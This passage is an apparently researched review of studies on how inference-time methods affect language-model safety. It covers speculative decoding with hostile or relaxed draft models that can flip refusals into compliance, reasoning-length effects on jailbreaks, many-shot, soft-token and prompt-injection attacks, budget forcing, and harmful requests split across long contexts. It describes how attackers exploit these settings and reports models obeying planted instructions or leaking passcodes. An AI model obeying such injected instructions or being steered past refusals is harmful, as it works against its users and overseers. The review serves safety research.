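| Lenience, l = 0.1 | 80% | 50% |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.09, δ = 0.3 | 80% | 0% |

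Typical acceptance makes the safer target even safer, because the target gives the complying token a probability below the threshold. The software always rejects that token and substitutes the target's most likely token, the refusal. A small difference between two targets, or between two phrasings of one request, can therefore determine whether the draft has no influence or complete control. A cautious draft could also make a permissive target refuse more often.

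These figures use the version of the rule in the *typical acceptance sampler* of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The sampler tests every drafted token and uses the target's top choice after a rejection. Medusa itself is more conservative, since the first token of each step is always the target's top choice and only the later ones are tested. The first word of an answer would then come from the target, but a draft could still matter if the decisive word came second, as in "I can" and "I cannot".

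Most tokens in an answer don't affect whether the model refuses, but the first few often do, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) confirms. Accepting one bad draft token near the start could therefore be enough to prevent a refusal, and there may be several chances for that to happen.

Cai and colleagues argued that matching the original distribution is usually unnecessary. They tested typical acceptance on writing and role-play tasks, where several continuations can be equally good, and found similar quality at higher speed. Refusing and complying are both fluent continuations of a harmful request, so such tests would miss a shift from one to the other.

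### What changes at temperature zero

The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software samples from them. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 would reduce the first target's probability of complying from 10% to about 4%. The complying token would then fail the typical-acceptance test.

At temperature zero, the most likely token has probability 1 and every other token has probability 0. The refusal is the target's most likely token, so complying has probability 0 under p. The exact rule therefore never accepts it, and typical acceptance rejects it because its threshold is above 0. If the draft proposes complying, the software replaces it with the refusal. Every token of the answer is the target's top choice, whichever draft is used.

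Lenience can break this protection. One form of it accepts the draft's token if the target's probability for that token, before applying the temperature, is at least a fraction l of its probability for the top token. (The paper prints the inequality reversed, evidently by mistake.) With l = 0.1, the complying token needs a probability of at least 0.09 and has 0.1. The draft's top choice is to comply, so a target that would always refuse by itself at temperature zero would now always comply.

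### A test with a hostile draft

Software can contain bugs that the proof doesn't cover. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether vLLM preserves refusals. The main experiment used three pairs of small models. One paired the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with a 1-billion-parameter draft model, and the other two were similar pairs from the Qwen2.5 family. About half of the 953 prompts came from the knowledge tests MMLU and ARC. The rest included 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks, and questions that test for bias and false beliefs.

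The core of the study has 16,783 samples, but far fewer are independent. The total includes 4,765 outputs from models running alone and 6,300 from repeating 420 prompts with drafts of five lengths. The study directly compares the target alone with exact speculative decoding on 2,859 pairs of outputs, one for each prompt and pair of models.

Kadadekar then built a hostile draft model by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on 12,800 pairs of answers with the preference labels flipped, so that it learned to prefer the harmful ones. On its own, this model refused 2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft model. When it drafted for the unmodified target, all 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model. A draft model compressed to 4-bit precision also gave identical outputs.

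Theory predicts this result at temperature zero, and Kadadekar presents it as a check on the software rather than a discovery. The check is still useful because a bug that let unverified draft tokens through would probably have shown up with a draft this different. Measuring the acceptance rate on harmful requests would be a further check. The rate should fall sharply with the hostile draft, and if it didn't, the server might not have loaded that draft.

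### The three criteria

Kadadekar's screen for safety changes has three criteria. The first concerns the size of the effect, measured by Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p_target − 2 arcsin √p_spec

Here p_target and p_spec are the rates of safe behaviour for the target alone and with speculative decoding. The same difference in percentage points produces a larger h near 0% or 100% than near 50%. This makes h suitable for safety tests, where a fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of failures. A stack of software and models passes if h stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on every task.

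The second criterion is an equivalence test, which requires enough evidence to rule out both a rise and a fall of three percentage points or more. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, can fail to detect a difference just because there is too little data.

The third criterion is byte identity, the share of outputs that match exactly. A share of at least 99.5% gets a "strong" flag. A lower share gets a "moderate" flag if the stack meets the other two criteria, so low byte identity can't cause a failure by itself.

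AdvBench refusal rates were the same with and without speculative decoding for all three pairs: 79% for the Llama target and 97% and 98% for the two Qwen targets. The largest effect size that Kadadekar reports for refusal, 0.024, comes from changing the number format of the Llama pair, which lowered its refusal rate from 79% to 78%. Both runs used speculative decoding, so the difference reflects rounding rather than the draft model.

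In the core study, 25 of the 27 equivalence tests passed. The other two were on knowledge benchmarks where both runs supposedly scored 100%, so the scores had no variation to test. A perfect score on MMLU or ARC is implausible for models this small and suggests a scoring problem, which would not affect the byte-for-byte comparisons.

### Why rounding changes some answers

Speculative decoding still changed 267 of the 2,859 outputs, or 9.34%. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Checking several tokens in one pass can change the order of addition from that used when producing one token at a time. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, it can reverse their ranking. The rest of the output may then differ too.

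vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, the program's user guide, accordingly calls the method lossless only up to the precision of the hardware. It adds that outputs can also vary with batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. This sort of variation can occur without any draft model, so a provider that never uses speculative decoding isn't free of it.

Only 10 of the 267 changes altered the safety classifier's verdict, probably because near-ties mostly involve choices such as which synonym to use, while refusing and complying are seldom almost equally likely. Kadadekar's test of bf16, a less precise number format, supports this explanation. With bf16, only 36–53% of outputs were identical to the originals, depending on the pair of models. In a sample of 600 changed outputs, the differences were mostly synonyms and equivalent phrasings, and no output switched between refusing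 and not refusing. The fall from 79% to 78% means that at least one verdict changed outside that sample.

The count of ten changes may slightly understate the problem. About half the comparisons are knowledge questions, which can't produce a change in safety. Without them, the rate is 0.7% of 1,404 comparisons, twice the 0.35% for the whole set. The classifier also matches text patterns, so it could miss an answer that became more detailed or more dangerous without gaining or losing a refusal phrase. But AdvBench refusal rates didn't change, so rounding showed no tendency to weaken refusals.

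### How far the result reaches

Kadadekar tested one version of one serving program with two model families, only at temperature zero. A larger test paired a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter draft model, and 83.9% of the AdvBench answers were refusals. Kadadekar never ran the large model alone, so we can't tell from that figure whether speculative decoding changed anything.

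The smallest difference the study could detect was 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points per pair of models. Combining repeated runs nominally lowers this to about 4.3 points, but half of the 48,072 additional samples repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Seeds have no effect at temperature zero, and the outputs were all identical, so these repeats add almost no information about new prompts. The study also counts one bf16 comparison as equivalent within three points, although jailbreak safety rose by 2.7 points. With only 120 distinct jailbreak prompts, the data can't rule out a true difference above three points.

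Kadadekar set the cutoff for h after seeing the results, at about four times the largest refusal effect, and acknowledges that this is circular. The results would also pass a conventional cutoff of 0.2. The byte-for-byte match with the hostile draft doesn't depend on any cutoff, so it is the strongest evidence in the paper.

Kadadekar also reports testing both exact and typical acceptance, but may not have tested the second. The study selected typical acceptance through a vLLM option called "probabilistic". *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection* (bedeks, 2026), a proposed fix to vLLM's code, treats that option as a form of rejection sampling that should use the draft's probabilities, which typical acceptance ignores. At temperature zero, the two rules give the same result anyway.

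### Sampling above zero and relaxed rules

No one appears to have published a safety test of speculative decoding above temperature zero, or of typical acceptance, lenience, Medusa or EAGLE at any temperature where the draft could affect the output. With exact acceptance, the proof gives good reason to expect no change beyond rounding and bugs. A relaxed rule could cause harm in theory, but nobody has measured how often it does with real models.

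Such a test would have to draw many answers to each request and compare refusal rates. Checking for byte-identical outputs wouldn't work, because two samples from the same model usually differ by chance. The most informative requests would be those the target model refuses only some of the time, since typical acceptance appears from the table to have its largest effect there. A run with exact acceptance and the same hostile draft model would show whether any change came from the relaxed rule.

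Providers can already use relaxed acceptance rules. Modular, which makes software for running models, lists typical acceptance as an option in its documentation, along with a separate setting that relaxes acceptance while a model is thinking. The second setting could affect the final answer even if the software checks that answer exactly, because a draft could alter the reasoning on which the target bases its answer. vLLM uses a strict rule by default.

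The provider chooses the draft model and the acceptance rule, but callers can often choose the temperature. A provider that tests a relaxed acceptance rule only at temperature zero could therefore miss problems that appear when a caller raises it.

### Using the draft to make a model safer

A draft's influence can also be useful. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used a small safety-trained model both to speed up a larger one and to make it safer. They trained TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to return to a refusal even after a harmful answer has begun. At each position, their method scores candidate tokens with

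P_M(x) + α · [P_m(x) − P_M(x)]

where P_M and P_m are the large and small models' probabilities and α sets the small model's influence. The method deliberately gives up the guarantee that the output will match the large model's.

The software tracks the *match ratio*, the share of recent tokens that the small model proposed and the combined distribution accepted. On harmless requests, the two models tend to favor the same tokens. On a successful jailbreak, the large model begins to comply while the small one favors refusal tokens, so the ratio falls. The software then raises α, the small model's weight, from 0.3 to 0.8 for the Llama-2 models, and considers the top tokens of either model instead of mainly those they share. If the large model refuses with probability 0.1 and the small one with 0.9, the score for refusing is 0.34 when α is 0.3 and 0.74 when α is 0.8. In the experiments, the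 software always picked the highest-scoring token, so in this case the switch would turn compliance into refusal.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested this with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. With 20 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 34.24% to 5.76% for Llama-2-7B and from 68.79% to 10.30% for Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training. False refusals by Llama-2-7B on XSTest barely rose, from 20.0% to 20.8% according to a model judge. Time per token also fell by 11% for Llama-2-7B and 29% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

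The method made the larger Llama somewhat less capable. Its GSM8K score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, probably because TinyLlama is poor at mathematics and still influences ordinary answers. A provider would also have to protect the small model from tampering, since replacing it with a hostile model could make the large one more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*SafeSpec* (2026) describes another defence built on speculative decoding. With Qwen3-32B as the target model and a 4-billion-parameter draft model, attacks succeeded 5% of the time on average, and the model refused 11% of XSTest's harmless questions. A hard-refusal strategy stopped nearly all the attacks but refused 67% of those harmless questions.

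## OpenAI's test of longer reasoning against attacks

A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that this often makes OpenAI's reasoning models harder to attack. When the model had a clear rule to follow, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, but it didn't fall when an attacker could freely reword a harmful request. The study shaped the debate that followed, though newer models have long since replaced the two it tested, o1-preview and o1-mini.

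### Two kinds of effort

The researchers varied how much the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in, and measured how often the attack succeeded at each combination. The measure of effort depended on the attack. A *many-shot* attack fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, so a longer prompt is a stronger attack. Another used a language model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. A third replaced words with *soft tokens*, which are vectors that a program optimises directly. This requires access to the model's weights.

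The models had no adversarial training (practice on examples of attacks) for these tasks. In the text experiments, the researchers didn't warn the models about attacks either, and only asked for more reasoning, as a user might for a hard mathematics problem. Adversarial training works best against attacks the developer has foreseen, and it often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. The result drew attention because longer reasoning has neither drawback.

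The measurement for the attacking language model is doubtful. The horizontal axis gives the reasoning the target used until the first success or the 25th attempt. If that is a total across attempts, an attack that works immediately counts as low-compute and one that never works as high-compute. The plot would then show success falling with compute even if reasoning made no difference. The many-shot results don't have this problem.

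### Arithmetic with injected instructions

Each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a block of attacker-controlled text that the model was told to ignore. Some problems were sums or products of two-digit numbers, and others came from MATH, a set of competition problems. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7.

Longer many-shot prompts succeeded more often, but at any fixed length, their success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues present most of their results as heat maps and print few percentages. One case shows how reasoning can help. After 22 examples that all ended in 42, the model's reasoning first raised the option of following the pattern, then identified the examples as part of the block the model had to ignore. The model worked out 66 × 53 and answered 3,498.

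Soft tokens were harder to resist. More reasoning helped in nearly all the tasks, but with enough unrestricted soft tokens the attack almost always succeeded. In one successful attack, the model solved the problem correctly, wrote a reminder to ignore the block, stated that the answer was 259, and then gave 42 as its final answer. The attacker had optimised the soft tokens to produce a normal chain of reasoning followed by the attacker's answer. Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer, at least when the attacker has the weights.

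### Browsing and rule following

In the browsing task, the model received a factual question and a web page containing the answer. The attacker had planted instructions in the page to output the word "COMPROMISED". This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. More reasoning reduced the attack's success to zero in most settings. In a longer browsing session, increasing the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference.

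The researchers also tested whether the models would keep to an unambiguous rule from OpenAI's specification for its models' behaviour. They count this among the tasks where reasoning helps. The paper plots success rates for the many-shot attack and for the attacking language model, but the test set is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

### Requests that the policy doesn't settle

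The misuse prompts came from StrongREJECT. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% of the time when the researchers reworded them as questions about the past. Extra reasoning didn't seem to lower the success rate on the reworded requests. The attacking language model was even more successful, finding a wording that worked within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

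Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity about which requests the model should refuse. For example, the model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but when the request was reworded to ask how people had done so in the past, it described some common methods in general terms. The automated grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, though a policy could reasonably allow it. If an attacker removes the harmful intent from a request but still asks for related information, a model that thinks longer may correctly decide to answer.

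This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't say how many of the answers counted as successful attacks were acceptable. If most were, the test mainly measured the grader's disagreement with OpenAI's policy and provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

A third test used 60 requests that clearly broke the policy, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks. The researchers scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request, and robustness rose almost steadily as the models reasoned longer. Compared with the test that used an attacking model, the requests were clearer violations and the attacks were fixed in advance. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the attacking model's ability to adapt as to the ambiguity of the policy.

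### Four conditions for a safe answer

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs four things to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its context, such as instructions from data.
2. A specification exists that states what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either from the prompt or from training.
4. It can apply the specification to the case in front of it, even if the case is unlike its training data.

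They write that their results show that reasoning helps with the fourth but don't concern the other three. In the arithmetic task, tags mark the untrusted text, and the prompt states the specification, which is to ignore that text. The model only has to apply this rule, and extra reasoning gives it more chances to notice that the rule applies. If no rule covers a request, the model has nothing to check the request against, however long it reasons. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who may reach better decisions with more time but can't repair a badly written law.

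Reasoning could still help with the others. A model might, for example, recall a rule from training more reliably if it reasons for longer.

Attacks on images suggest that the fourth condition has a further requirement. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of adversarially altered pictures, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps only if the model can already follow instructions on attacked input. They tested three versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different amounts of adversarial training. They gave each version a picture containing a planted message, and the attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the message.

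The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is harder to attack. Telling the most robust version to ignore text in the picture raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. The same instruction barely helped the middle version (7.0 to 7.2), and the attack on the least robust version succeeded despite it. Each figure averages only two runs, and the experiment tested the effect of an instruction rather than of reasoning length. But McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, which gained little from longer reasoning until they made its image encoder more robust.

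### Human attackers

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They targeted OpenAI's actual policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. After the attackers had found 20 successful prompts for each level, the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
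|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker who could choose the lowest level would have needed, on average, about half as many attempts as one who faced the highest. The three levels in between were about equally hard to attack. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages.

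The success rates of prompts from other levels probably overstate the benefit of reasoning. Each level was tested on its own set of 80 prompts, which had succeeded at the other four levels. If prompts that succeed at higher levels are stronger, the lowest level had a harder test than the highest.

These results also complicate the split between clear and ambiguous policies. OpenAI's real policies are less clear than an order to ignore a block of text. More reasoning still made human attackers work harder, but it didn't stop them.

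### When more reasoning helps the attacker

More reasoning didn't always make attacks less successful. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning. Its success rate rose as reasoning increased, then fell towards zero. OpenAI explains in its summary of the study, published under the same title (2025), that the model must be able to solve the problem before it can give an answer based on the solution.

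An attacker who controls the reasoning budget could therefore look for a setting at which the model can do what they want but doesn't reason enough to detect the attack. That setting may lie between the lowest and highest, so a developer who tests only those two could miss the worst-setting rate. Similarly, attacks on the untuned Ouro models, which are looped, succeeded least often after a single pass.

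The same rise has appeared in newer models. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports an attack success rate against GPT-5 of 14.0% at minimal reasoning and 23.0% at low. The rate was 0% at medium, but the researchers suspect that separate filters blocked most of the requests. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) also found GPT-5-mini most vulnerable at low effort, in a test of 50 requests at the minimal, low and high settings.

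An attacker without access to the setting can still influence how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that some prompts make a model think less, which makes other attacks more effective. This worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. A provider can watch for it because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. Most of the study's other attacks didn't shorten the reasoning, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain their success.

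At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers describe models getting stuck in unproductive loops and suggest that an attacker could cause this deliberately. However, the comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning made the attacks succeed, because a confusing attack could both prolong the reasoning and produce the wrong answer.

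### Results on newer models

Later tests of proprietary models support a weaker claim than the original one. More reasoning often helps against attacks, but the gain varies a great deal and sometimes reverses. (Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found gains in open models too, but only if attackers can't see the reasoning.)

The first large check came from a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models acting as agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but made almost no difference to o3-mini. They call the evidence inconclusive.

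Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, compare how often prompt injections succeed with thinking on and off. The next table, from the card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
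| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut successful attacks by more than half in coding but raised them by about three quarters in browsing. The browsing result is unlikely to be due to chance, since attackers broke 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and 60 with it off. For Opus 5, thinking made little difference anywhere.

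In Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the model was less robust with thinking on the benchmark built from the public competition. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic described this as a departure from previous Claude models, in which thinking had increased robustness. But the card's tables include earlier exceptions. For instance, single attacks on Sonnet 4.5 in computer use succeeded 41.8% of the time with thinking and 19.0% without.

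The same card shows how much a success rate of zero depends on the attacker. In an older computer-use test, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 200 attempts with thinking on, while the attack success rate without thinking was 28.6%. Anthropic then switched to a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios with thinking and 85.7% without, a difference of one scenario out of 14. This is compatible with the o1 study, which found that attack success tended to zero only when the attacker's effort was fixed, but it makes that finding less reassuring.

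Turning thinking on or off is also a cruder change than moving between effort levels. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested injections against GPT-5.6 Terra at three effort levels, and the attack success rate fell only from 19.4% at low effort to 17.6% at high. Differences between models can be much larger. On a newer injection benchmark in the Opus 5 card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, both with thinking on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) also concludes that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general capability.

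The largest recent gain from reasoning comes from a task with a clear goal, as the o1 study would lead us to expect. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had agents shop in simulated online marketplaces where exactly one product best met the user's request. The marketplaces steered buyers towards other products using methods such as sponsored listings and fees that appeared late. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high. Without the steering, it bought the right product 100% of the time even at low effort, so the extra reasoning mostly made up for the steering. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then stopped improving.

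In a harder version with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort chose correctly 90.0% of the time without steering. With steering, it chose correctly in none of 50 attempts, because each time it stopped at the first page and bought an acceptable product. The model had information about what the user wanted, but no amount of reasoning about the first page could reveal a better product on a later page.

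## Open models held to a fixed thinking budget

The o1 study gives few details of how OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning, and outsiders couldn't control it directly. Anyone who runs an open model can limit its reasoning to an exact number of tokens. When researchers did this with 12 open models, larger budgets generally made the models better at ignoring instructions planted in their input, but no better at refusing harmful requests. Other experiments had conflicting results on refusals. In one, models refused more as they reasoned more, and in another, models gave the fewest unsafe responses when they didn't reason at all.

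### Budget forcing

An open reasoning model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends it, and then the answer. *Budget forcing*, a method from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, controls when that marker appears without changing the model's weights. Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the software inserts the marker and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out. If the model is about to end its reasoning after 400 tokens, the software leaves out the marker and adds "Wait," so the model continues.

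The method gives precise control, but a model cut off after 100 tokens may still be restating the question, which isn't the same as having learned to think briefly. Models can instead be trained to reason to a requested length, as with the L1 models in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). But training changes the weights, and the smaller L1 model was less safe than similar models, which the paper attributes to fine-tuning on mathematics and science alone.

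### Planted instructions and harmful requests

Wu and Xiang used budget forcing on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi families, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They ran three tests:

- *Prompt injection*, with 500 prompts that each hide an unrelated instruction in a block of text. In one, the model has to explain a law on corporate accounting, and the text ends by asking what books are made of. The prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the text.
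- *Prompt extraction*, with 570 attempts to make the model reveal a passcode that its instructions tell it to protect.
- *Harmful requests*, with 450 plain requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model refused.

QwQ-32B ignored the planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. It protected the passcode about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. With 450 requests, the 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect but not one as large as QwQ's 40-point gain on planted instructions.

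Wu and Xiang explain the contrast much as the o1 study did, by noting that the first two tests put a clear rule in the prompt, while harmful requests are more ambiguous. This is plausible, although the point at which a model decides to refuse may matter too. Repeating the injection test without the rule would show how much of the gain depends on it. The planted instructions were also simple and fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well longer reasoning would work against an attacker who adapts.

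### Scoring the reasoning itself

Those results count only the final answer. Wu and Xiang also scored the reasoning, counting a failure if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in it, whatever the model answered. By this measure, the trend reversed, and robustness fell as the models thought longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and the reasoning models lost 20 to 40 points on harmful requests.

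A simple calculation shows why length matters so much here. Suppose each token has the same probability p of being bad, given that no earlier token was. The probability that one token is fine is 1 − p, and the probability that L tokens in a row are fine is (1 − p)^L. The probability of at least one bad token is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.0001, the formula gives about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000. If the risk varies from token to token but never falls below p, these figures are lower bounds.

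Scores on this measure can only get worse with length, because extending the reasoning doesn't remove anything already written. A model that has failed at 500 tokens has still failed at 5,000, even if it corrects itself in between. A model would probably fail the injection test even for a correct response to the attack, such as noting that the text asks what books are made of, that the answer is paper, and that it should ignore the question. Wu and Xiang call their finding an "inverse scaling law", but its direction follows from the scoring rule, and the experiment adds only the size of the drop.

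The risk per token probably isn't constant either. If R1-Qwen-14B failed 10% of the time within 100 tokens, p would be about 0.001. At that rate, failures would reach 80% by about 1,500 tokens and nearly 100% by 16,000. The paper reports only that robustness at 16,000 tokens was below 20%. Unless robustness was close to zero, the risk must have fallen as the reasoning went on, or some prompts must have been much less risky than others. The risk may fall because a model that has already dismissed an instruction is unlikely to reconsider it.

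### When a bad token does harm

Whether a bad token matters depends on who can read the reasoning and what the model can do while it reasons. Wu and Xiang point out that someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the answer, so a passing mention in the reasoning helps them little. But a passcode leaks as soon as it appears in reasoning the attacker can see. Visible reasoning can also contain dangerous instructions even if the model then refuses.

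Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' reasoning, but this protection is imperfect. In a public competition that Wu and Xiang cite, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Tool use is a more serious concern because a model that can send an email while it is still reasoning can't unsend it if it later decides the email was a mistake. In that case, a single bad step should count as a failure, whether or not anyone can see the reasoning.

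To simulate this, the researchers told open models that they could write tool calls inside their reasoning. They used 750 prompts containing planted instructions to make an unwanted call. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of them with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% with 8,000. The perfect score may mean little, because 100 tokens leave hardly any room for a call. Measuring how often the model made the calls it was supposed to make would help show whether it was resisting the instructions or just lacked room. The models also had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, so a model trained to do so could behave differently.

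### Suppressing the reasoning

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeChain* that removing models' reasoning made them much safer. They tested six models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason like its large model, R1. One setting inserted an empty block of reasoning, so the model had to answer at once. Another inserted a single sentence saying, in effect, that the model could answer without much thought. A third used budget forcing to prolong the reasoning until the software had blocked ten attempts to stop or the model had written 10,000 tokens.

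The next table gives unsafe-response rates for three of the six models.

| Model | Requests | No reasoning | One sentence | Default | Forced longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 5.8% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| R1-7B | WildJailbreak | 10.8% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 48.0% |
| R1-32B | StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| R1-32B | WildJailbreak | 1.2% | 7.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
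| R1-70B | StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 0.3% | 44.7% | 13.1% |
| R1-70B | WildJailbreak | 1.2% | 5.2% | 32.8% | 26.4% |

On both benchmarks, all six models were least safe at their default reasoning length, which is also the setting most people use. The worst setting therefore again lay between the extremes. Forcing longer reasoning clearly made the larger models safer on StrongREJECT, but most of the gains on WildJailbreak were small. R1-7B's gain there was six of 250 prompts.

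Part of the advantage of not reasoning comes from the scoring. The judge, Llama Guard, scored the reasoning and the answer together, so a response without reasoning could be unsafe only in its answer. Jiang and colleagues also scored the two parts separately for the R1 family. On StrongREJECT, 58.9% of responses had unsafe reasoning, an unsafe answer or both, while 36.5% had an unsafe answer. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 51.1% and 43.0%.

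Joint scoring therefore accounts for over a third of the failures on StrongREJECT and about a sixth on WildJailbreak. Most of the difference remains. With no reasoning, the six models averaged about 1% unsafe responses on StrongREJECT and 4% on WildJailbreak. (The separate scores also include the full R1, so the two groups of models don't match exactly.)

Joint scoring also helps explain why longer reasoning could improve the result here but could only worsen Wu and Xiang's score for reasoning. Llama Guard gives one verdict on the whole response, so a model that starts badly and then corrects itself can presumably still pass.

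Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong instinct for safety that their reasoning can override. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that writing out reasoning suppresses a model's built-in safety. The source of this instinct is unclear. R1-70B started as a Llama model with thorough safety training, but the other five started as base models or mathematics models, and suppressing their reasoning worked about as well.

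The models may also have refused harmless requests, but these tests can't detect that because they contain only harmful ones. A low unsafe-response rate also doesn't prove that a model refused. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, compressed reasoning models to save memory and found that many became less harmful only because their attempts to help failed. Compressing the stored keys and values even made refusals rarer. An R1 model without reasoning is probably less impaired than these compressed models, but Jiang and colleagues don't separate refusals from failed answers.

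### Reconciling the two results

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Wu and Xiang's smallest budget was 100 tokens, while *SafeChain* found the largest improvements with no reasoning or just one sentence of it. If most of the damage happens within the first 100 tokens, refusal rates could stay flat between 100 and 16,000 tokens and still improve sharply at zero. Testing the same models at budgets between zero and 100 tokens, with the same requests and judge, would show whether this is right.

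What the model reasons about probably matters as well. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. Extra tokens might therefore help if the model uses them to consider whether to answer rather than to plan the answer. The correlation doesn't establish this, since a model that has already decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety. Still, other researchers have found that long reasoning about something harmless can weaken a model's refusal of a harmful request.

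### Harm that the model has to piece together

Reasoning can help more when the harm isn't obvious from the request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful AdvBench requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the fragments through long passages from books and asked the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The model had to put the request back together before it could recognize that it was harmful.

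They ran GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at three effort levels. The next table shows how often it fulfilled the harmful request.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| 64,000 tokens | 88% | 60% | 37% |

(The paper also gives an average over all context lengths, but its figure for low effort doesn't fit these results.)

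Without the surrounding text, nearly all the benefit came from raising effort from low to medium. In the long text, high effort helped a good deal more, but the model still fulfilled over a third of the requests.

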